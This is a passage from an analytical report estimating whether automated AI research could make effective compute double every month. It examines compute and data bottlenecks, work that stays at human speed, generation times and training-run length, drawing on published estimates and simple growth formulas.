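By the best estimates, the loop has a fifth to a third of the strength it would need to sustain itself, or up to about 60% if r is 2. Effective compute could double every month at a steady rate without self-sustaining acceleration, because that takes only about two thirds of the strength needed for the loop to sustain itself. Monthly doubling would require each ECI point to bring two to three times as much benefit as the corrected figures show.

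If λ is 1, growth in algorithmic efficiency would also take about 21 months to get within 10% of its final rate in the monthly row. By then the ECI would be rising by about 50 points a year, more than three times as fast as Anthropic's old trend. The gain per point would be unlikely to stay the same throughout. The eventual rates also depend on growth from outside the loop. If companies stopped adding researchers and chips, the doubling time would lengthen in every row except the last.

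## Would computing power, data or human work hold the pace down?

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay, was doubling about once a month in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The supply of chips to run experiments, the supply of text for models to learn from and the number of research staff all grow far more slowly. How much the extra AI labour speeds up research depends on how well it can make up for the slower growth of these other inputs.

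### When only one input grows

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it mostly can't. Bakers and ovens are complements, because a bakery with one oven gains little from a hundred bakers.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At σ = 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions. Redwood Research's rule for the speed of research assumes σ = 1, the boundary between substitutes and complements.

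Suppose research labour and experimental compute matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies the labour while the stock of chips stays the same. Research effort rises by these factors:

| Growth in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.4x | 1.3x | 1x |
| 10x | 4.3x | 3.2x | 1.8x | 1x |
| 100x | 30x | 10x | 1.98x | 1x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2x | 1x |

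The first three columns barely differ when labour only doubles, so a company's experience with small increases in labour is a poor guide to large ones. With σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. If λ is 1, algorithmic efficiency that now doubles every 7.6 months would then double every 3.8 months at best, however many AI researchers the company ran. The limit on research effort is higher if compute matters less, and would be a tenfold increase if compute's weight were one tenth instead of one half.

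### What companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when people still did nearly all the research. During that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, their response to prices gives σ:

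ln(compute / researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rises by σ%. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a model that counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A test on a small AI model may reveal little about a huge one, so useful tests may have to grow along with the leading models. Their model therefore divides research compute by the compute of a full training run, which gives roughly the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

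Both answers come from the same spending. Over the decade, companies put a growing share of their research money into compute. If they were buying raw computing power, its price was falling, and they bought much more of it in place of labour. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, the price was rising faster than wages because the leading models were growing so quickly. Spending more on something as its price rises suggests that nothing else can replace it.

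Whether a software intelligence explosion can happen depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, progress accelerates after full automation whenever r is above 1. In the in-between case, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort has to be above 1. If they are complements, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

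Neither estimate is solid. The 2.58 falls to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute another way, and to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when they use only the years from 2020. Accounting for the size of training runs also changes the result completely, which shouldn't happen if raw computing power were the right input.

The estimate based on experiments has worse data. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it is always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

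### How much compute goes to experiments

Better figures on research compute have since appeared. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research and development with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
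|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training data that AI generates), basic research and models the companies never released. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

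These figures fit badly with research compute being a third of training compute. Even if that ratio is wrong, Whitfill and Wu's estimates wouldn't change as long as the true ratio stayed the same over time, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. But nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The figures also suggest how much compute a company could move to research if its stock of chips were fixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024. If OpenAI had cancelled its final training runs, turned away every user and given all its chips to experiments and other research, its research compute would have risen by about half. That is a little over half a doubling, or less than three weeks of growth at one doubling a month.

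A company has more room to move compute from experiments to final training runs than the reverse. When final runs take only a tenth of the compute budget, the company can make one several times as large by running fewer experiments, though this slows the search for better algorithms.

### Could experiments get smaller or better?

Even if labour can't replace experiments, more labour might reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier's size give reliable answers, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

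A fixed factor, however large, doesn't change whether progress accelerates. For that, the smallest useful experiment would have to keep shrinking. Suppose σ is zero, r is 1 and the stock of chips is fixed. For software to double every month, the number of useful experiments must also double every month, so after a year each experiment would have to be about 4,000 times smaller than at the start. Researchers might manage this for a few months, but a full year is hard to imagine.

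Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that more research could improve the methods. But such extrapolations have a mixed record. In 2020 an influential OpenAI study used small models to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text, and it recommended too little text. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected the advice in 2022, and other researchers later traced the mistake partly to the small size of OpenAI's models.

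AI agents might also choose their experiments more carefully. *TasteVal* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5, using a setup that made it keep thinking between experiments instead of just waiting for results. The agent began to write down numerical predictions in advance and set conditions for stopping a run early. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but total cost rose by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. A 1.38-fold gain also equals only about 1.4 months of progress from new models on this test. If that trend is exponential, efficiency on this test doubles about every three months, which makes better models a more promising source of savings than longer thinking.

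Computing power may not be the main constraint for weaker agents yet. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects with OpenAI's Codex agent on much more powerful chips, and the resulting papers' review scores fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The limit was the agent's ability to design experiments. But these were small projects with models from the spring of 2026 or earlier. As agents get better at designing experiments, chip shortages should matter more.

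### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Computing power may limit progress even after researchers find a better method, because some methods help only when used with a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

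Researchers took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same standard. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, but undoing the improvements together showed a combined gain of 7.9x, because they partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements the team couldn't test still left the total below 100x.

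Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). The transformer's advantage grows with scale. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating that trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of about 350x. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of training text multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. Measured in doublings, the two together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain.

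Their total is 2.1x a year, or a doubling every 11 months. Much of that growth required no new ideas. Suppose a company makes no discoveries but trains ever larger transformers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to rise 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but wouldn't rise at all when compared with an earlier transformer. If training compute stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too.

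Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how a software-driven acceleration could then stall. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T training compute, and suppose

ability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 adds nothing until the company has more compute. Automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms every month without producing a better model.

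The same group offers a less gloomy reading, in which companies may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, human or AI researchers would have good reason to seek methods that get more out of small training runs, as many academic laboratories already do. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5x a year, which is no slower than Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the largest models. This supports the group's view, since all of the fall came at a level of performance that is very modest by today's standards.

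The study's results also need some caution because its largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Small errors in the measured trend would change the 350x figure a lot. The study also leaves out better data, reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

The study also suggests that small experiments could be somewhat useful to a company short of chips. A single test on tiny models would have made the transformer look only 8 times as good as the LSTM. But Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast both improved with scale, which revealed the transformer's growing advantage without a large training run. AI researchers could do the same for new designs, although they would still need large runs to confirm the result and benefit from it.

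### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen to time horizons if compute were the only thing driving AI research. In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments. Efficiency then settles at r times the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together,

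growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here k measures how strongly time horizon responds to effective compute. Since k and r are constant in the model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon.

As a check, they looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each contain models of several sizes trained with the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They then used OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

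Monthly doubling looks unachievable in this model. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so time horizon could double every month only if compute did too. But this conclusion follows from the assumption that labour makes no difference, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start.

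The recent record doesn't fit the model well either. Since 2024, the time horizon's doubling time has roughly halved, while growth in the supply of new chips has slowed and training compute has stayed roughly on its old trend. Some of that speed-up may be a one-off gain from reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Even so, growth in time horizon can evidently speed up for a couple of years without faster growth in compute, and monthly doubling would be remarkable even if it lasted less time than that.

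Leading companies have also avoided the slowdown so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. These companies' computing power can grow faster than the total supply of chips if they take a larger share of it, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power still goes to other uses. Once they can no longer increase their share, keeping up this pace would require total chip production to grow faster.

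### When human text runs short

Models learn first from text that people wrote, and the supply is limited. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress.

The amount of text a faster pace would need depends on whether the speedup comes from more computing power or better software. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and training text should grow in proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to their product, so text has to grow with the square root of compute. If training compute grows 5x a year, text must grow about 2.2x. If training compute doubled every month, text would have to grow 64x a year. A speedup from software alone would put less pressure on the supply of text, because a fixed stock of chips can process only a limited amount.

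But software progress may itself depend on better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent algorithmic progress actually comes from improving data, from filtering web pages to writing material for the later stages of training. They think filtering probably gives a one-time gain, while companies can keep producing data for later training, increasingly with AI's help. They also cite an opposing view that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage of text would matter much less.

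People may also struggle to provide good examples for a model that is already better than they are. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the model's attempts. Nobody has to write out a solution, so the model can go beyond what people know how to do.

This reduces the need for text but increases the need for computing power and suitable problems. Every attempt at a problem uses chips, and Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning gets far less useful computation out of each chip than ordinary pretraining does. Generating synthetic data also uses the same R&D budget as experiments. For anyone trying to double software every month with a fixed stock of chips, the shortage of data is therefore partly a shortage of computing power.

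AI research is unusually well suited to this kind of training. An agent can change some code, run it and see within hours whether a small model trains faster. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, progress may have to wait for real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

### Faster at what?

If progress is fastest where computers can check the results, AI could speed up its own development without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility by dividing AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which determine what AI contributes to the economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so this feedback loop can sustain itself whatever happens to the broad ones.

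Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every month, but each doubling adds half as many points to some measure of broad usefulness as the one before, starting with 10. After a year, efficiency has risen about 4,000-fold, but broad usefulness has gained less than 20 points. A shortage of data on practical work could produce this pattern if ordinary training were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at running a project or treating a patient.

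Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend beyond AI research to other easily checked work, such as software, games and much of mathematics. They imagine old mathematical puzzles being solved while progress in messier fields remains slow. The evidence so far fits this view. The speed-up of 2024 was clearest in programming and mathematics, and in METR's newer tests models were much weaker at tasks that need judgment.

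One kind of ability may lead to the other. An AI that is only good at optimising benchmarks might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while they work. Either would help in fields where data is scarce. But such an AI might be good at making small, measurable gains and poor at finding breakthroughs like these. A narrow acceleration could also bring in less money than a broad one, making it harder to pay for the chips needed for the next round.

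The same thing can happen inside AI research, where Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the cost of that process every month, the total falls from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. It never falls below 50, so doubling the efficiency of one process every month can at most double overall efficiency once. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get only twice as fast.

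### Work that stays at human speed

The arithmetic is the same when people are the slow part. Let h be the share of the original work that stays at human speed, and let AI do the rest s times as fast. Then

total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can't help with 10 of them. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast overall. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days. Even if AI's part took no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so the total speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

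Reassigning staff doesn't remove this cap. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, staff who used to spend a tenth of their time on the rest can spend all their time on it. They then get through ten times as much of it, which is the same limit. Going further would require more staff, or people who work faster.

The estimates in the previous section imply that researchers would have to become 13 to 27 times as productive for effective compute to double every month. The next table shows what that requires.

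| Share of work at human speed | Highest possible speed-up | Speed needed on the rest for 13x | Speed needed on the rest for 27x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10x | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | 20x | 35x | Impossible |
| 2% | 50x | 17x | 58x |
| 1% | 100x | 15x | 37x |

Monthly doubling is therefore out of reach if more than about 8% of the work stays at human speed, and on the more demanding estimate the limit is under 4%. Choosing which problems to pursue and judging ambiguous results could easily take up that much of a researcher's time, and so could meetings and approvals.

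A company could avoid the cap, though, by letting AI do the remaining work somewhat worse than people would. An AI that picks research directions less well than a good scientist might still be worth using if it decides in minutes and the experiments it wastes use little computing power. If they use a lot, a shortage of chips makes human judgment harder to give up.

The share of work that needs people should also shrink as AI improves. In Tadepalli's model, each 1% improvement in technology reduces the human-only share by a fixed percentage. At 0.5%, the share halves and the cap doubles every time the technology improves fourfold. Starting from a 10% share, six doublings of the technology would cut the share to 1.25% and raise the cap to 80x. At 0.1%, six doublings would cut it only to 6.6%, for a cap of 15x. The share never reaches zero in this model, so some cap always remains.

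No one has measured how quickly the share falls. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks, but add that there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Whatever the rate, most of the benefit of automating research comes late. Going from almost nothing to 26% of the work, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August, raises the cap on the speed-up only to about 1.35x. Going from 74% to 99%, a rise of about the same size, would raise it from about 4x to 100x. A company could automate most of its research and see only a moderate speed-up, then accelerate sharply as it automates the last few tasks.

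## How short can one round of AI development become?

Even if every research task were automated, a better training method would not improve the AI systems doing the research until someone had used it to build a better model and put that model to work. The generation time is the length of this whole loop.

### The gain each round must bring

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives a simple formula linking generation time to doubling time. If a round takes T months and multiplies some quantity by a certain gain, the doubling time is

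D = T / log2(gain)

where log2(gain) is the number of doublings in the round. Monthly doubling therefore requires a gain of 2^T. The right-hand column shows the gain at the 3.1-month doubling time used earlier for effective compute.

| Length of a round | Gain needed for monthly doubling | Gain at a 3.1-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,096x | 15x |
| 6 months | 64x | 3.8x |
| 3 months | 8x | 2x |
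| 1 month | 2x | 1.25x |
| 2 weeks | 1.4x | 1.1x |

The time between releases is easier to observe than generation time, but the two can differ a lot. Suppose a company starts a three-month training run every month. A new model comes out every month, but the people and agents who designed it were working with models at least three months older. If each model is twice as good as the last, the release interval and the doubling time are both one month. The generation time is at least three months, and each generation brings at least an eightfold gain. The three overlapping runs also have to share the company's chips.

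The time between model releases is now short. Anthropic announced at least five models between November 2025 and June 2026, two of them nine days apart, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two months. Some releases may be further-trained versions of an existing model, so release dates don't show how long it takes to build a new one. Companies can also use a model for research before they release it, which shortens the round of development without changing the release dates. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

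### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on growth equations in which every improvement feeds back instantly, but real feedback arrives in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a speaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to get round the loop, and the volume jumps each time it does.

If every round takes six months, ten years contain 20 rounds. Each could bring an enormous gain, but 20 finite gains produce a finite result. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never take less than a day, because ten years then contain at most about 3,650 of them. A quantity can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, so the length of a round has to shrink towards zero.

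The rounds also have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Halving each time is enough, as in the earlier example of AI researchers who speed up their own computers. But if the first round lasts six months and the following ones last a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, their total length has no limit. Ord calls the requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

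If rounds shrink fast enough, the size of the gain from each one hardly matters. Even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough, because their sum still grows without limit. But no gain per round, however large, can make up for rounds that don't shrink fast enough.

Even with a minimum round length, the doubling time can keep shrinking if each round brings a larger gain. If successive three-month rounds bring gains of 8x, 64x and 4,096x, the doubling time falls from a month to two weeks and then to about one week. It levels off only if the gain per round does.

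Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would multiply ability by a roughly constant factor. An intelligence explosion would then have several phases. Progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues as a new, faster exponential, until ability approaches some ceiling. (If each round added a constant amount instead, growth would end up linear.)

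This is the clearest route to a monthly doubling that lasts. Suppose the first round takes six months, each round multiplies effective compute by four, and each is 30% shorter than the last. The doubling time starts at three months. The first three rounds take about 13 months in total, and the fourth takes about two months, which brings the doubling time down to one month. If rounds can't get any shorter than two months, effective compute keeps doubling monthly for as long as the fourfold gains continue. If each round is only 10% shorter than the last, reaching a monthly doubling takes about 40 months.

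The minimum length of a round depends on what has to happen in it. Ord's argument does not set that minimum at two months or any other length.

### From seconds to decades

Different ways of improving AI have very different generation times.

| What AI improves | Length of a round |
|---|---|
| Scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and act) | From seconds |
| Post-training of an existing model | Usually shorter than pretraining |
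| Pretraining of a new model | Months |
| Successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips | Decades |

New data centres also take years to build. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Rounds that depend on ever larger data centres therefore get longer as AI grows.

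If a scaffold improved once an hour, a gain of 0.1% each time would double its quality every month, but it would need about 730 such gains every month. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly, because the model inside stays the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, reaches a similar conclusion from theory, which is that a system can refine itself only up to a limit without new data, computing power or contact with an outside environment. This makes an hourly loop a poor candidate for monthly doubling that lasts, though it doesn't show how high the limit is.

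### How long a training run should be

Pretraining is probably the most important of the slow steps. Epoch AI's *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025) uses data on 38 large language models, each among the five largest when it was released. Training times for these models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

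Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. By then runs would last about nine months. A company planning a longer run would get a better result by starting later, with improved chips and algorithms.

A short calculation gives the same limit. Suppose the run has to finish on a fixed date and uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts. If these improve at a combined rate g, a run of L years gives effective compute proportional to

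L × e^(−g × L)

This is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the best length is about 8.6 months.

If algorithms doubled every month instead, g would be about 8.6 and the best length would fall to 1.4 months. A company that started a three-month run would finish with a worse model than one that waited and then trained for six weeks. Companies would therefore have reason to make their runs much shorter, though the runs could be somewhat longer if companies found ways to adopt new algorithms midway.

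Training runs of six weeks may already be common. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. On 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would take 29 days. Anthropic hasn't published the lengths of its runs, so this calculation shows only that such short runs are feasible. Chan and colleagues report that runs can take three months or more, though, and on Epoch AI's trend the largest would now last about seven months.

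### What shorter runs cost

A company can shorten its training runs by using some of its efficiency gains for speed. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency. The company could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Of the 4.9 doublings in efficiency, 1.6 go into speed and 3.3 into ability, so the round produces about a third less progress than it would have if the run had stayed at two months.

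Most of this loss is temporary. Cutting training runs from three months to one reduces training compute by 1.6 doublings, a one-time loss equal to about seven weeks of progress at one doubling a month. But if each run is 10% shorter than the last, every round loses about another 0.15 doublings.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, training runs also have to take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is proportionally larger when acceleration is very fast. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means it takes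 two doublings.

The delay is also larger if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their runs. The note simulates this case, starting when software already doubles about once a month or faster. The last three columns show how many months pass before the model reaches infinity, which is a convenient marker rather than a forecast.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | First software doubling | No retraining | Runs start at 30 days | Runs start at 100 days |
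|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The exponents that Chan and colleagues use imply about 2.6 doublings, which falls between the second and third rows. Part of the delay occurs because the simulated company splits its computing power equally between training and research. The simulation also sets no minimum length for a training run. If real training runs have a minimum length, Ord's argument rules out the infinity in both retraining columns.

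Both Forethought analyses assume that a company can finish a training run faster by spreading it over enough chips. If it can't, retraining could slow progress much more, according to the note. Forethought also acknowledges that fast progress might not leave enough efficiency gains to keep shortening the runs.

### Improving the same model again and again

A company could avoid long training runs by keeping one pretrained model and improving it through repeated post-training. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements made after pretraining were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally about a hundredfold. A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, enough for ten weeks of monthly doubling, after which the company would need another gain as large. The gains also applied to particular areas, such as one kind of task, so a series of them wouldn't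 necessarily double general ability.

Pretraining loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, so the progress between them is a useful test of how fast post-training can improve models. The gain of 22 points on Anthropic's index is worth about five doublings of effective compute, at the 4.5 points per doubling that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the ECI. OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart, so the doubling time was about 2.2 months. That is less than half the required pace, even though training models to reason was new and the easiest gains were still available. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far repeated post-training can go. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since started falling quickly, so the company evidently still finds better pretrained models worth building.

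### What a delay does to the feedback

A long generation time doesn't prevent AI progress from feeding on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share that gets through) / increase in difficulty

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity. Only a share of it carries through to the next model, for example because tests or human reviewers can't keep up. The denominator is how much harder research becomes after the same improvement. Improvements grow from one round to the next if the ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

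The delay isn't in the formula, so a slow loop can amplify itself and a fast one can fade. What the delay does limit is the speed of amplification. However much a company spends on research, the extra progress can grow no faster than

ln(reproduction number) / delay

The extra progress can multiply by the reproduction number at most once per delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month delay, it takes at least six months to double. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and the same delay, it takes almost two years. These doubling times apply to the extra progress, not to ability itself. A shorter loop can overcome this limit, but more spending can't.

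Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay rather than measuring it, and the other numbers in the scenarios are also illustrative. In the most extreme scenario, AI goes from broad competence to far greater ability in 0.45 years, which is less than one delay. So even if the loop is slow, large gains already on their way from earlier work can produce a short burst of very fast progress.

The relevant loop may also run through several companies. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, three research groups each have a reproduction number below 1, but learn enough from each other that their combined number is above 1. One company's generation time would then be an incomplete measure of the loop, because some of its improvements would come back to it through competitors.

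### Steps that have to happen in order

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why a very large AI workforce couldn't make rounds arbitrarily short. The article summarises a longer paper, *The bounded parallelizability of R&D*. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would first have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times.

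AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. The first is that experiments and training runs include computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or other technical advances. The second is that researchers have to divide the work and learn from each other's results. AI agents may be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this advantage to bring a large but limited one-time improvement.

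Thinking time is less likely to set the minimum length of a round. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that extra agents don't speed up new insights, because these come one after another, but that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in a few days. Suppose a round takes six weeks of thinking, then six weeks of training and tests. Thinking 100 times as fast cuts the first part to about ten hours, but the round still takes just over six weeks. To double every month, progress would then have to grow 2.6-fold each round.

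The weakest part of Ord's route is the assumption that the gain can stay that large. In the standard growth model, rounds of equal length bring equal gains only if r is exactly 1. If r is higher, the gains grow, but they could level off in Trammell's model, where useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents.

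If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the limit makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI itself, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and then progress stops accelerating. Together with a minimum round length, this last case would produce the faster but steady exponential growth that Ord describes.

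Even with better coordination, the gains will shrink each round if r is below 1 with chips held fixed, as the evidence so far tentatively suggests. Keeping a steady pace would then require more chips or other outside inputs every round. Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time on a problem such as NanoGPT, to find how many agents can work together before adding more stops helping, and how far better coordination tools can raise that number.

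## How long could monthly doubling last?

Anything that doubles every month gains an order of magnitude every 3.3 months. If effective compute could still rise by ten orders of magnitude, monthly doubling would reach that limit in 33 months, compared with more than eight years at the 3.1-month doubling time used earlier. Even a thousandfold error in estimating the limit would change how long monthly doubling could last by only ten months.

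These figures are maximums. Progress could slow long before it reaches a limit, because the remaining gains get harder to find.

### A simulation of software alone

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress after full automation, with the stock of chips held fixed. They use growth equations similar to those of Chan and colleagues, but add a second input, experimental compute, which doesn't grow. They also let r fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Software therefore never becomes infinite, unlike in the earlier example with a constant r.

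After each doubling of software, the length of the next one follows from

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra AI researchers help when experimental compute is fixed. At the central value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 23% faster.

| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up from full automation | 8x | 2x to 32x |
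| r at full automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 11 orders of magnitude | 6 to 16 |

For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden suppose that AI replaces every researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers estimated, on average, that this would make AI progress as a whole five times as fast, which implies about tenfold for software. The growth model gives 15-fold. The extra copies contribute a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the faster thinking contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5. Speed contributes more because 30 slower researchers might duplicate each other's work, while one fast researcher doesn't. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median, eightfold, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements. They measure the speed-up against the pace of 2020 to 2024, so some of it has probably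 happened already.

Their value for r starts from an estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to include gains made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past improvements needed ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because software will be closer to its limits by 2030.

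The reduction in r from 4 to 3 looks too small. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions give labour and experimental compute equal weight, so holding the supply of compute constant should cut r by about half. They argue that the most useful experiments are as big as the leading training runs, so growth in compute never increased the number that could be run. If r halved at that step, the rest of their method would give a final value of about 0.8, which is closer to the evidence on research returns discussed earlier.

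### What the results mean as doubling times

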